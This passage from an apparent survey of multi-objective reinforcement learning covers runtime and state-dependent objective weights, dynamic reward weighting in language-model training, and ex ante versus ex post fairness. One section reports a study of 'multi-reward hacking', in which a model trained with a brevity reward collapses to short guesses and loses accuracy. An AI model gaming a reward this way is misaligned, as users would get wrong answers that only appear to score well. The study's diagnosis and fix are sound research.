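The store of separate networks, which adapts Natarajan and Tadepalli's idea, performs as well as the conditioned network when each set of weights lasts a long time. When the weights keep changing, no network trains long enough to learn accurate values, and the agent keeps choosing old networks whose value estimates are too high. Training on past weights helps mainly after rare, large changes, because when the weights change steadily the agent already encounters a wide enough range of them.

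### Which weights to train on

Many newer methods train a policy on randomly drawn weights before deployment. For example, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) trains a traffic-signal controller that can give buses priority. The controller trains for 500,000 steps per intersection, and the objective weights can then be changed without retraining.

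The choice of training weights matters because equal steps in a weight may have very unequal effects. Heo, Rim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management*, want operators to be able to shift weight from service quality to saving resources when a server fails. They trained agents with several fixed weights α on resource use and found that the number of running network functions, such as firewalls, fell towards its minimum, with the excess shrinking roughly as $e^{-\lambda\alpha}$, where λ ≈ 145 on one network. On that network, about half the possible reduction has happened by α = 0.005, so if training drew α evenly from 0 to 0.05, nine-tenths of the draws would cover only the remaining half. They therefore draw α from the density $\lambda e^{-\lambda\alpha}$, which spreads the outcomes evenly. Their agents adapted to different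 weights much better than agents trained with fixed weights.

Another option is to relabel stored experience with different weights. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this for CAPQL, Lu and colleagues' algorithm, which otherwise uses each piece of experience only for the weights under which the agent gathered it. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drawback, using a simulated one-legged robot that falls within a few dozen steps, whatever weights it receives. If the algorithm replaces those weights with the trade-off that the robot achieved, the policy trains on only a narrow range of weights.

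### How closely behaviour follows the weights

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that applies the weights only after PPO has limited each objective's update. The algorithm also discourages the policy from ignoring its weights. During training, it compares the policy's action probabilities under two nearby sets of weights and penalises the policy unless the difference in behaviour is proportional to the difference in weights. After five million training steps, the algorithm had an expected utility of 556 on a simulated humanoid with two objectives, compared with 367 for the best competing algorithm. It scored 398 against 216 on a four-legged robot, and 3,500 against 3,440 on a building-control task with nine objectives. Without the penalty, the humanoid policy produced only a single trade-off between the objectives.

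Expected utility does not measure whether the user gets the requested behaviour. To compute it, researchers usually take, for each set of weights, the score of the best solution the agent found under any weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can therefore score well while ignoring the weights. In the game Snake, an ordinary PPO agent without weights as input had an expected utility of 1.99, compared with 1.97 for an agent conditioned on the weights.

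One proposed measure is the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return, which is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return. With 30 evenly spaced sets of weights, the correlations for the three objectives in Tetris were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for avoiding death, but −0.16 for food and −0.66 for an objective related to corpses.

A negative correlation as strong as −0.66 probably means that training went wrong. If one objective's weight rises and the others shrink in proportion, an agent that always follows the best policy will never get less of that objective. If the old policy earned more of it than the new one, the old policy would also score higher under the new weights, because it was already at least as good under the old ones. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the reward design may be the cause.

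They also changed the weights halfway through a 1,000-step game of Tetris, from equal weights on combinations and fast drops to all the weight on rotating pieces. After a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory of earlier steps, the agent rotated pieces much more often.

In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a simulated humanoid responds to its weights. The weight on walking in a given direction is fixed, and the user sets the weights on five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They raised each style weight in turn from 0.05 to 0.95 and shrank the other four in proportion. The table shows the average change in normalised reward per unit of weight, over three training seeds in each of two simulators.

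| System | When training combines the objectives | Change in the chosen style | Change in each other style | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | At the reward | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| ProtoMotions | After limiting each update | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| MimicKit | At the reward | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| MimicKit | After limiting each update | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

Huang and colleagues treat changes in the other four styles as unwanted side effects, but the user asked for some of these changes, because the total weight on those styles falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

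The results also give only mixed support for applying the weights late. In ProtoMotions, combining the objectives in the reward gave about three times the hypervolume of the late method (0.32 to 0.10), while in MimicKit the late method did better (0.29 to 0.24). Both methods were tested without the penalty for ignoring the weights. Huang and colleagues leave robustness to weights that change during use for future work.

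### Planning for the next change

A policy that accepts new weights at any moment is not usually trained to anticipate changes in them. Training normally draws one set of weights for each run and keeps it to the end. The conditioned network's learning rule also treats the weights as fixed, because it uses the same $\mathbf w$ to evaluate the present state and the next.

Suppose a mining cart can collect 10 units of the first ore at one mine, or 8 units of whichever ore it chooses at a second mine. The first ore is currently worth 1 per unit and the second is worth nothing. An agent that expects these prices to last goes to the first mine. If there is an even chance that the prices will swap before the cart arrives, the first mine is worth 5 on average and the second is worth 8. The second mine is the better choice whenever the chance of a swap is above one in five.

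An exception is *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* (Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa, 2023), which models how the weights evolve and plans over pairs of a state and a set of weights. This gives an ordinary decision problem if the model is right, but weights may be harder to predict when they depend on a user's preferences than when they depend on a price. The monitoring agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also takes its weights as an input, but it updates them itself by a known rule.

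User-set weights also work only if a weighted sum can express what the user wants, so they do not help someone who wants the middle action in the three-action example.

### Weights computed from the state

If a rule w(s) gives the weights for each state, the reward at each step is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbf w(s) \cdot \mathbf r(s,a)$$

When the weights depend only on the present state, the weighted sum of the objectives depends only on the current state and action, so it is an ordinary Markov reward that any standard algorithm can learn from. It can also be written as a sum with fixed weights over a longer list of objectives, which has a separate copy of each original objective for every state.

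A state-dependent rule can be much easier to write down than the equivalent list of fixed weights, but Skalse and Abate's limits on a single reward still apply. Their example for the lowest-return rule has only one state, so a state-dependent rule can give it only one set of weights. To go beyond these limits, the state would have to include information about the past, such as the accrued reward. The designer must also know in advance how the trade-off should depend on the state, and the rule may give the agent a reason to seek out states with favourable weights.

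Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, use such a rule for a two-wheeled robot that must balance while driving round obstacles to a goal. The same wheels do both jobs. The reward is

$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{balance}} + (1-\beta)\, r_{\text{navigation}} + r_{\text{safety}}, \qquad \beta = \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{2|\theta|}{\pi}\Big)$$

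where θ is the robot's forward or backward tilt in radians. The weight on balance is 0 when the robot is upright, 0.11 at a tilt of 10 degrees and 0.5 at 45 degrees. The safety term penalises excessive speed and, in risky states, strong acceleration. Training uses β only to compute the reward, and the finished policy runs without it.

Measurements during training support the idea. In the one-third of updates where the robot tilted least, the balance objective's gradient was on average 36 times as large as the navigation objective's, compared with only 1.2 to 1.3 times in the other updates. A constant weight on balance small enough to let the robot drive when upright might therefore be too small when it starts to fall.

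The next table compares success rates on a fixed map and on randomly generated maps with many obstacles.

| Method | Fixed map | Hardest maps |
|---|---|---|
| β computed from the tilt | 98% | 95% |
| β learned as a function of the state | 57% | 74% |
| β adjusted between runs, constant within each run | 0% | 0% |
| High-level policy that commands a motor controller | 72% | 2% |
| Constant blend of the actions of two separately trained policies | 39% | 0% |

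On the physical robot, the policy with the tilt rule succeeded in 95% of trials without further training.

The paper makes no comparison with the simplest alternative, which is the same reward with β held constant throughout training. The closest version it tests keeps β constant within each run, but that version's failures are partly due to the penalties on speed and acceleration. Without those penalties, it succeeded in 50% and 25% of runs, though the robot tilted much further.

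The trained robot's largest tilt per run averaged only 0.14 radians (8 degrees), which gives a β of 0.09. Navigation therefore had more than 90% of the combined weight for nearly all of a typical run. A small constant β might have worked almost as well, unless the rule matters mainly early in training, when the robot presumably tilts further.

### Learned weight controllers

A designer who does not know the right rule for setting the weights can train a second network to find one. Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) do this in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* for a four-legged robot that carries a stack of loose boxes over slopes and steps. They first train a policy that takes two weights as input, one for walking and one for keeping the boxes in place, and hold the weights fixed during each run. They then freeze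 this policy and train a weight adjuster, which sets the weights as the robot walks. The adjuster cannot observe the boxes directly and relies on the robot's joint and motion sensors. It changes the weights less often than the robot moves its legs, and training penalises abrupt changes.

In eight real-world tasks, the robot succeeded 85% of the time with the policy that takes weights as input and 67.5% of the time with a fixed-weight baseline. Some of the difference may come from the training. The first policy trained in 16,384 parallel simulations and the baseline in 8,192, and the two handled dropped boxes differently.

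The adjuster controls the robot through the weights it sets. The adjuster itself learns from a fixed weighted sum of rewards for following speed commands and keeping the boxes steady, so the definition of success does not change. The walking policy never trained with weights that change during a run, but the adjuster learns what happens when they do.

Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to teams. The user sets fixed team weights on two objectives, completing the task and saving energy. A controller shared by the agents then gives each agent its own weights at every step, based on that agent's memory of what it has observed. Training repeats three steps:

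1. For each objective, estimate how much an agent's action helped the team, by comparing it with other actions the agent might have taken while its teammates' actions stay the same.
2. Combine these estimates using the agent's own weights, and update the policy.
3. Run the new policy, judge the results by the team weights, and adjust the controller in the direction that would have made the update in step 2 more useful.

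For example, an agent near an uncovered landmark might put more weight on the task while a teammate saves energy. The team weights still determine which joint policy is best, so the controller can only help the agents find that policy.

Xia and Herrmann tested the method on four small tasks with two or three agents. In Spread, the agents cover landmarks without colliding. In Formation and Line, they arrange themselves in a circle or a row. In Reference, two agents have to tell each other where to go. The table gives the hypervolume and its standard deviation over three seeds.

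| Task | Team weights only | Constant weights for each agent | Weights set at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,570 ± 9 | 1,581 ± 30 | 1,595 ± 20 |
| Formation | 2,179 ± 23 | 2,187 ± 8 | 2,196 ± 16 |
| Line | 1,959 ± 26 | 1,957 ± 22 | 1,966 ± 24 |
| Reference | 2,567 ± 22 | 2,587 ± 28 | 2,587 ± 28 |

Setting the weights at every step performed 0.4% to 1.6% better than team weights alone, and less than 1% better than constant individual weights. These gains are about as large as the variation between seeds. The improvement was largest in Spread, where the agents have to keep adjusting to one another's positions. During a Spread run, the individual weights changed from step to step and differed between agents, but Xia and Herrmann could not link these changes to distinct roles, because the tasks don't separate roles clearly enough.

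## Weights adjusted while a language model is trained

A developer may want a language model's answers to be correct, short and well formatted. Models often learn these objectives at different speeds, so some researchers change the objectives' weights from one training step to the next. They treat these weights as a tool for optimising the model, with no role after deployment.

Most of this work builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a score r, usually a weighted sum of its rewards. GRPO turns the scores into advantages,

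$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

using the group's mean and standard deviation, and makes answers with positive advantages more likely. The stated weights may differ from the effective ones, because rewards that vary more have more influence on the result, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) points out. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately before adding them up. Their method, also called GDPO, is a common baseline.

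### Hypervolume and gradients

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one objective at a time. Its answers were shortest after about 165 steps, but clarity peaked only after step 240. The researchers argue that with fixed weights, training effort keeps going to objectives that have stopped improving.

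One of their two methods rewards gains in hypervolume. With two objectives, each outcome covers the rectangle between itself and a reference point such as (0, 0), and the hypervolume is the total area covered, with overlaps counted once. In the three-action example, the outcomes (9, 1) and (1, 9) cover an area of 17. Adding (4, 4) raises the area by 9, to 26, although no weighted sum would choose that outcome.

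After each training step, the method tests the model on a validation set and calculates ΔHV, the amount that the model's average rewards add to the hypervolume of the best earlier versions. In the next step it multiplies every answer's weighted score by

$$m = 0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

The multiplier is 0.5 if the model has made no progress and approaches 2 for very large gains. It applies to the whole weighted sum, so the user's weights keep their proportions.

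With GRPO the multiplier should do almost nothing. Multiplying every score in a group by m multiplies both the top and the bottom of the advantage formula by m, which then cancels. (A small effect could remain if the score also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model.)

Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems from Math500 with three policy-gradient methods, GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. They rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and measured clarity by looking for steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". Compared with three settings of fixed weights, the hypervolume method had better averages on all three objectives in four of nine cases. In the one of those four that used GRPO, accuracy was 85.0% with the hypervolume method and 83.2% with fixed weights, and average length was 619 tokens instead of 701. Because the multiplier cancels in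 GRPO, much of that difference probably comes from variation between runs.

The other method doesn't need a user's preferences. It adjusts each weight according to the objectives' gradients, $\mathbf g_i$:

$$I_i = \mathbf g_i \cdot \sum_k \mathbf g_k, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}$$

Here η is the learning rate, and a larger μ makes the weights change more slowly. $I_i$ estimates how much a small step on objective i would improve the unweighted sum of all the objectives. For example, if the gradients are (2, 0) and (−0.5, 1), then $I_1$ is 3 and $I_2$ is 0.25. With η/μ = 0.1, equal weights become about 0.57 and 0.43.

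The next table compares this method with equal fixed weights. Each cell gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the undominated versions of the model. The last column comes from the hypervolume experiment, which used a different learning-rate schedule and tighter limits on each update.

| Algorithm | Gradient-based weights | Equal weights, same settings | Equal weights, hypervolume experiment |
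|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 | 83.0%, 861, 0.960 | 83.2%, 687, 0.935 |
| REINFORCE | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 | 76.0%, 1,336, 0.850 | 79.8%, 872, 0.994 |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 | 82.0%, 847, 0.937 | 82.0%, 720, 0.940 |

Gradient-based weights look clearly better than equal weights under the same training settings. But with REINFORCE, equal weights under different settings gave almost the same accuracy, with much shorter and clearer answers. Training settings can therefore matter more than the choice of weights.

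The gradient method reached its best results about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70, while the hypervolume method saved almost no steps. Both methods brought little benefit on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

### Responding to how much each reward varies

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, avoid the cost of calculating separate gradients. Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, uses each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean across the current batch of answers:

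$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}$$

They reason that once nearly all answers earn the same reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise. If a reward can be negative, they first shift it so that its mean is positive. With GDPO, they apply the weights to the normalised rewards.

For a pass/fail reward with success rate p, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 at 50% and ⅓ at 90%. If a model formats 90% of its answers properly and gets 50% right, format would get a weight of 0.25 and correctness 0.75. The rule also gives high weight to rewards that the model almost never earns. At a success rate of 1%, the coefficient is about 10, so that reward would get 91% of the weight if the other reward had a success rate of 50%.

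He and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and rewards for format and correctness. They also trained the smaller model to summarise 2,560 Reddit posts. A Gemini model scored each summary out of 10 for quality and out of 10 for conciseness. The table shows accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and the total score for summaries.

| Method | Tool calling, 1.5B model | Tool calling, 3B model | Summaries, 1.5B model |
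|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.25% | 34.57% | 14.69 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 |
| GRPO, stage-aware weights | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 |
| GDPO, stage-aware weights | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

Stage-aware weights come first in every comparison, but some margins are tiny, such as 0.08 percentage points for the 3B model with GRPO. Each figure is the average of four evaluations, which don't capture differences between training runs. In tool calling with GDPO, all three versions of the 1.5B model ended with similar rewards, and the stage-aware version just learned the format sooner. The method's clearest advantage is speed, because it adds less than 3% to the time per step, while gradient-based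 weights add 159% to 189%. The experiments by He and colleagues used only two rewards at a time.

### Easy rewards that crowd out hard ones

If one reward is much easier to earn than another, it may dominate training even when its weight is small. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. With equal weights, the model's answers shrank to bare guesses of about nine tokens. It solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when trained on correctness alone. When the weight on brevity was reduced to 0.1, it solved 21%.

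GRPO's normalisation helps explain this. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and four of them are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answers score 0.1 and the others score 0, and normalisation turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1. A weight of 0.5 gives the same advantages.

Li and colleagues address the problem by rewarding brevity only in correct answers. A wrong answer scores 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. With this reward, the model solved 58% of problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than when it was trained on correctness alone. The goal differs from the weighted sum because a short wrong answer no longer gets any reward. Liu and colleagues also recommend making an easy reward conditional on a harder one.

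### Weights that depend on the prompt

Some reward models use weights that depend on the prompt, much as the two-wheeled robot's weights depended on its tilt. An early example is ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). According to *reward-lens* (2026), it scores each answer on 19 objectives and uses a small network to turn the prompt into 19 weights that add up to one.

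These weights help define what counts as a good answer. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, which might suit a request for a recipe, the more helpful answer gets the higher reward, 0.78 against 0.64. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which might suit a question about medicines, the safer answer does, with 0.74 against 0.48. A model trained on this reward learns to favour helpfulness for the first kind of request and safety for the second.

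More recent methods also use the weights when generating text. In *Meta-Aligner* (2026), a small network chooses weights for each prompt and passes them to the language model as input. Training alternates between improving the language model and the network. *MATO* (2026) starts from the user's weights and keeps optimising them while the deployed model generates text.

### Weights that favour the worst-served group

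When users disagree about what makes a good answer, training on their pooled preferences gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls this a failure of procedural fairness. Suppose 90% of users want brief answers, 10% want detailed ones, and the model is brief with probability p. The average share of satisfied users is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, where the model never satisfies the minority. Maximising the satisfaction of the worse-served group instead gives p = ½.

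MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early method of this kind, according to *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a related method, group-robust preference optimisation, which solves

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\mathbf w}\; \sum_g w_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

apart from a penalty for moving too far from the original model. $L_g$ measures how poorly the model fits group g's preferences, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Training raises the weights of groups with high losses, so the model learns to reduce the largest loss instead of the average. These weights also disappear after training, but they have changed what the model is trained to do.

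*APPA* (2026) adapts the weights of groups that differ in their answers to opinion surveys. On questions from a global survey, training raised the alignment score of the worst-served group from between 0.66 and 0.72 to between 0.81 and 0.84 across three models. On a harder version of the task, training directly on the lowest group score helped the worst-served group less than APPA did, so optimizing that score directly may not be the most effective way to raise it.

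*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reads the user's preferences from the prompt. During training, an adversary chooses which preferences the model is trained on. On two pairs of objectives, the model did better on its worst-served preference than any competing method did. Here the adversary doesn't change what the model should do for a given user, but if the model can't serve everyone well, more training on some preferences may make it serve others worse.

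### Telling a new goal from a new route

A reader can check a weighting rule by asking how it would rank two answers to the same prompt at the end of training. If it always ranks them as the original weights would, the schedule doesn't change the trade-off between objectives. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, give more weight to rewards that vary more within a group of answers. They multiply each normalised reward by its own standard deviation, which undoes the normalisation:

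$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k A_k}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}$$

where r is the weighted sum with the original fixed weights. Two answers to one prompt therefore keep their order. Compared with GRPO, the method takes smaller steps on prompts where the rewards conflict. Even so, Jiang and colleagues report that it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics from 39.0% to 42.2% and kept more answers within the length limit. Better results are therefore not evidence of a new goal.

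Changing the step size can still affect which prompts the model handles well. *CurveRL* (2026) argues that the best weights on prompts depend on the training objective, so a rule that reweights prompts may implicitly prioritize some improvements over others.

If the weights still depend on the model's performance at the end of training, and improving one objective harms another, the schedule usually changes the goal. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply each objective's original weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is its average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from the effects of normalisation, setting $\gamma = 1$ amounts to minimising the weighted sum of the squared shortfalls, $(1-s_k)^2$. The rule thus optimises a nonlinear utility function, as do weights taken from the slope of such a function at a running average. For example,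 with equal original weights, average rewards of (0.5, 1) have a higher sum than (0.6, 0.85), but the second pair is better under this rule because its squared shortfalls total about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the first.

Their experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fit this account. GDPO with fixed weights reached an average accuracy of 42.6% with 487 tokens per answer. The new rule, with γ = 0.75, reached 49.9% with 856 tokens, and stage-aware weights reached 47.4% with 855. Both schedules produced longer and more accurate answers than the fixed weights did, but fixed weights that favoured accuracy more might have done the same.

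A schedule can reverse the designer's priorities. He et al. suggest multiplying their weights by fixed priority weights, such as 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. If 90% of answers are correct and 50% are short enough, accuracy ends up with only ⅔ the weight of brevity.

With two objectives, the gradient method of Lu, Wang and colleagues moves the weights back towards equality once the model can no longer improve its current weighted sum. The gradients then point in opposite directions and the objective with the smaller weight has the longer gradient, so the rule raises that weight. But the learning rate falls during training, so the weights may stop changing before they are equal. In the experiment, which had three objectives, the weight on conciseness settled at about 0.2.

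A developer could test any schedule by continuing to train with the original weights. If the balance between the objectives then shifts, the schedule may have trained the model toward a different goal. The test works best once progress has levelled off, because the balance can shift while the model is still learning, even if the goal has stayed the same.

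## Whether to judge fairness between stakeholders on each run or on average

Suppose the three actions with outcomes (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) divide a payoff between two stakeholders, Ann and Bob. With the sum of logarithms as the utility function, the best choice under ESR is the middle action, which gives each of them 4 for certain. The best policy under SER is to toss a coin between the outer actions, which gives each an expected payoff of 5 but leaves one with 9 and the other with 1. Economists would call the SER policy fair ex ante, before chance resolves, and the ESR policy fair ex post, once the outcome is known. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, describe the choice between the two as a problem for any policymaker who cares about equality and is unsure how a policy will turn out.

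### What the curve stands for

If Ann and Bob care only about their expected payoffs, both prefer the coin toss, but ESR ranks it lower. SER matches their preference but violates the independence axiom, which Harsanyi's theorem requires. SER ranks (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally, so under independence it should rank a coin toss between them equally too, but it ranks the toss well above either.

Now suppose that each person's utility is the logarithm of their own payoff. A sure 4 is worth log 4 ≈ 1.39 to each of them. The coin toss is worth ½ log 9 + ½ log 1 = log 3 ≈ 1.10, the same as a sure payoff of 3. Both people now prefer the middle action, but SER ranks the coin toss higher.

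The choice therefore depends on what the curve in the utility function represents. If it describes how people feel about risks to their own payoffs, ESR matches their preferences. If it expresses the designer's dislike of inequality, the designer has to decide whether equal prospects are enough.

A utility curve meant for the outcomes of single runs can easily be applied to averages by mistake, or the reverse. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which players keep their coins or invest them in a common pot, which grows by a factor f before everyone shares it equally. A player's utility is their expected share of the pot, raised to the power β, plus the coins they expect to keep. A β below 1 is meant to represent risk aversion, and in the experiments it strongly reduced cooperation, even when players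 knew f.

The exponent can explain this without risk aversion, because it makes the pot less attractive even when its size is certain. With two players, four coins each and f = 1.5, each player gets 6 coins if both invest and keeps 4 if neither does. At β = ½, the 6 coins from the pot are worth only √6 ≈ 2.4, while the 4 kept coins are still worth 4. Orzan and colleagues also use SER, so the exponent applies to average payoffs and does not penalise variation between runs.

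### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967 with an example that *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) retells with Ann and Bob. An indivisible prize is worth 4 to whichever of them gets it. It can go directly to Ann, or a coin toss can decide between them. The sum of expected utilities is 4 either way, so Harsanyi's rule ranks the options equally, but Diamond preferred the toss because it gives Bob a chance.

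ESR also ranks the options equally if its utility function treats Ann and Bob alike, because every run ends with one winner and one loser. SER with a strictly concave function ranks the toss higher, because it gives each of them an expected return of 2.

*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) shows how general the conflict is. In its example, someone considers (8, 5), a payoff of 8 for themselves and 5 for another person, at least as good as (7, 7). Then they learn that a coin flip will decide the payoffs, and that heads will give them 1,000 and the other person nothing. For tails they now prefer (7, 7), to compensate the other person for the risk of getting nothing. The paper proves that even one such reversal violates independence, which requires that the payoffs on heads not affect the choice for tails. Five leading economic models of fairness therefore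 cannot express this concern when extended to lotteries by averaging utility over outcomes, as ESR does.

SER has a limitation too, because it ignores whether people's payoffs rise and fall together. Suppose one coin toss gives two people either 1 each or 0 each, while another gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. Many people would prefer the first toss because both people share the same fate. SER cannot express this preference, because each person's expected payoff is ½ under both tosses. ESR can express it if utility is the smaller of the two payoffs, which averages ½ under the first toss and 0 under the second. But ESR cannot express it if utility is a sum with a separate term for each person, such as a sum of logarithms.

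Harsanyi doubted that coin tosses make an allocation fairer. According to Fleurbaey, the philosopher John Broome instead argued that having had a fair chance is itself a good, so a loser who had one is better off than a loser who did not. If losing gives Bob a utility of 1 after a toss and 0 otherwise, even a plain sum of utilities favours the toss, and the independence axiom still holds. An agent that used this approach would need to record whether it had held a lottery. Fleurbaey left the details to future research, and *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) takes up the question.

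People may not give a single answer when asked which kind of fairness they want. Participants in an experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (*When Fair Isn't Fair*) most often chose the ex ante fair option when they decided beforehand, but switched to the ex post fair one when they decided afterwards.

### A rule for shared risks

Fleurbaey finds a serious fault in both criteria, and the three-action example shows the one in SER. Under SER, (4, 4) ranks above both (9, 1) and (1, 9), but a coin toss between those two ranks above (4, 4), even though it is certain to produce a lower-ranked outcome. Fleurbaey gives the example of a climate change that will help either the high or the low latitudes at the expense of the other. Nobody's expected utility falls, so the change looks harmless beforehand, but it is certain to make the distribution of well-being much worse.

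A coin toss that gives Ann and Bob either 9 each or 1 each can't create inequality between them. If they care about expected payoffs, both prefer this gamble to a sure 4 each, but ESR with the sum of logarithms selects the sure 4.

Fleurbaey's solution is to replace each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the payoff that would be just as good if everyone received it, and then average these equivalents over runs. For the sum of logarithms, the equivalent is the geometric mean of the payoffs. For example, the outcome (9, 1) is as good as (3, 3) because both have a product of 9, so its equivalent is 3.

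| Option | ESR, sum of logarithms | SER, sum of logarithms | Average geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) for certain | 2.77 | 2.77 | 4 |
| (9, 1) for certain | 2.20 | 2.20 | 3 |
| Coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | 2.20 | 3.22 | 3 |
| Coin toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1) | 2.20 | 3.22 | 5 |

The new rule rejects the gamble that creates inequality and accepts the one that doesn't. It is a form of ESR that uses the geometric mean as the utility function. The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank guaranteed outcomes identically but rank gambles differently, so a designer who uses ESR must choose between them carefully.

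The rule has drawbacks. Like ordinary ESR, it assigns no extra value to Diamond's coin toss unless the utilities already include the value of a fair chance. It also makes policies hard to evaluate separately for one part of the population. For example, a decision that affects only living people may depend on how well off the dead were.

### Fairness in every run

In the 2025 workshop paper *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues argue that research on fair agents has relied too much on SER. Their example is power plants that should serve every neighbourhood of a city well each day, not just on average. Their utility function is the product of the returns.

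In an example from Chouaki and colleagues, one action leads to (5, 2) or (3, 4), and another leads to (8, 0) or (1, 7), with equal probability in each case. The first action scores higher under ESR (11 to 3.5), and the second scores higher under SER (15.75 to 12). They consider the first action fairer, but acknowledge that its average return of (4, 3) is lower on both objectives than the second's (4.5, 3.5). If the objectives are the payoffs of two people who care about their average payoffs, choosing by ESR leaves both worse off. If each person's utility is the square root of their payoff, both prefer the first action.

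Under SER, a small gain in the average can be enough for an unequal option to score higher than an equal one. Suppose one option gives (10, 10) for certain and another gives (0, 20) or (20, 1) with equal probability. If utility is the product of the two objectives, the gamble scores 105 under SER and the certain option scores 100, because the gamble's average is half a unit higher on the second objective. Under ESR, the gamble scores only 10, while the certain option still scores 100.

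The product is a questionable choice for ESR, however, because it rewards shared risks. A coin toss between (8, 8) and (0, 0) has an expected product of 32, while (5, 5) for certain has a product of 25. An agent optimising for ESR would take the gamble, even though this lowers each person's expected payoff from 5 to 4 and can leave both with nothing. The geometric mean avoids this because it scores the gamble at 4 and the certain outcome at 5.

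Chouaki and colleagues also adapted EUPG, the policy-gradient method for ESR, to teams in which each agent learns its own policy. They tested it on a delivery task with different types of household, training for ten million steps with five random seeds. To measure fairness, they divided the share of each type served by its share under the best proportional plan, and took the lowest ratio. The median was about 90% with either two or three agents. A single controller for the whole team and a team in which each agent served only one type were equally fair, but with two agents they needed about 350 and 400 steps per run respectively, compared with fewer than 300 for the new method. Separate agents can therefore learn to be fair in single runs, but the experiment did not test whether SER would have been less fair, because none of the methods optimised it.

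### Fairness while a run is under way

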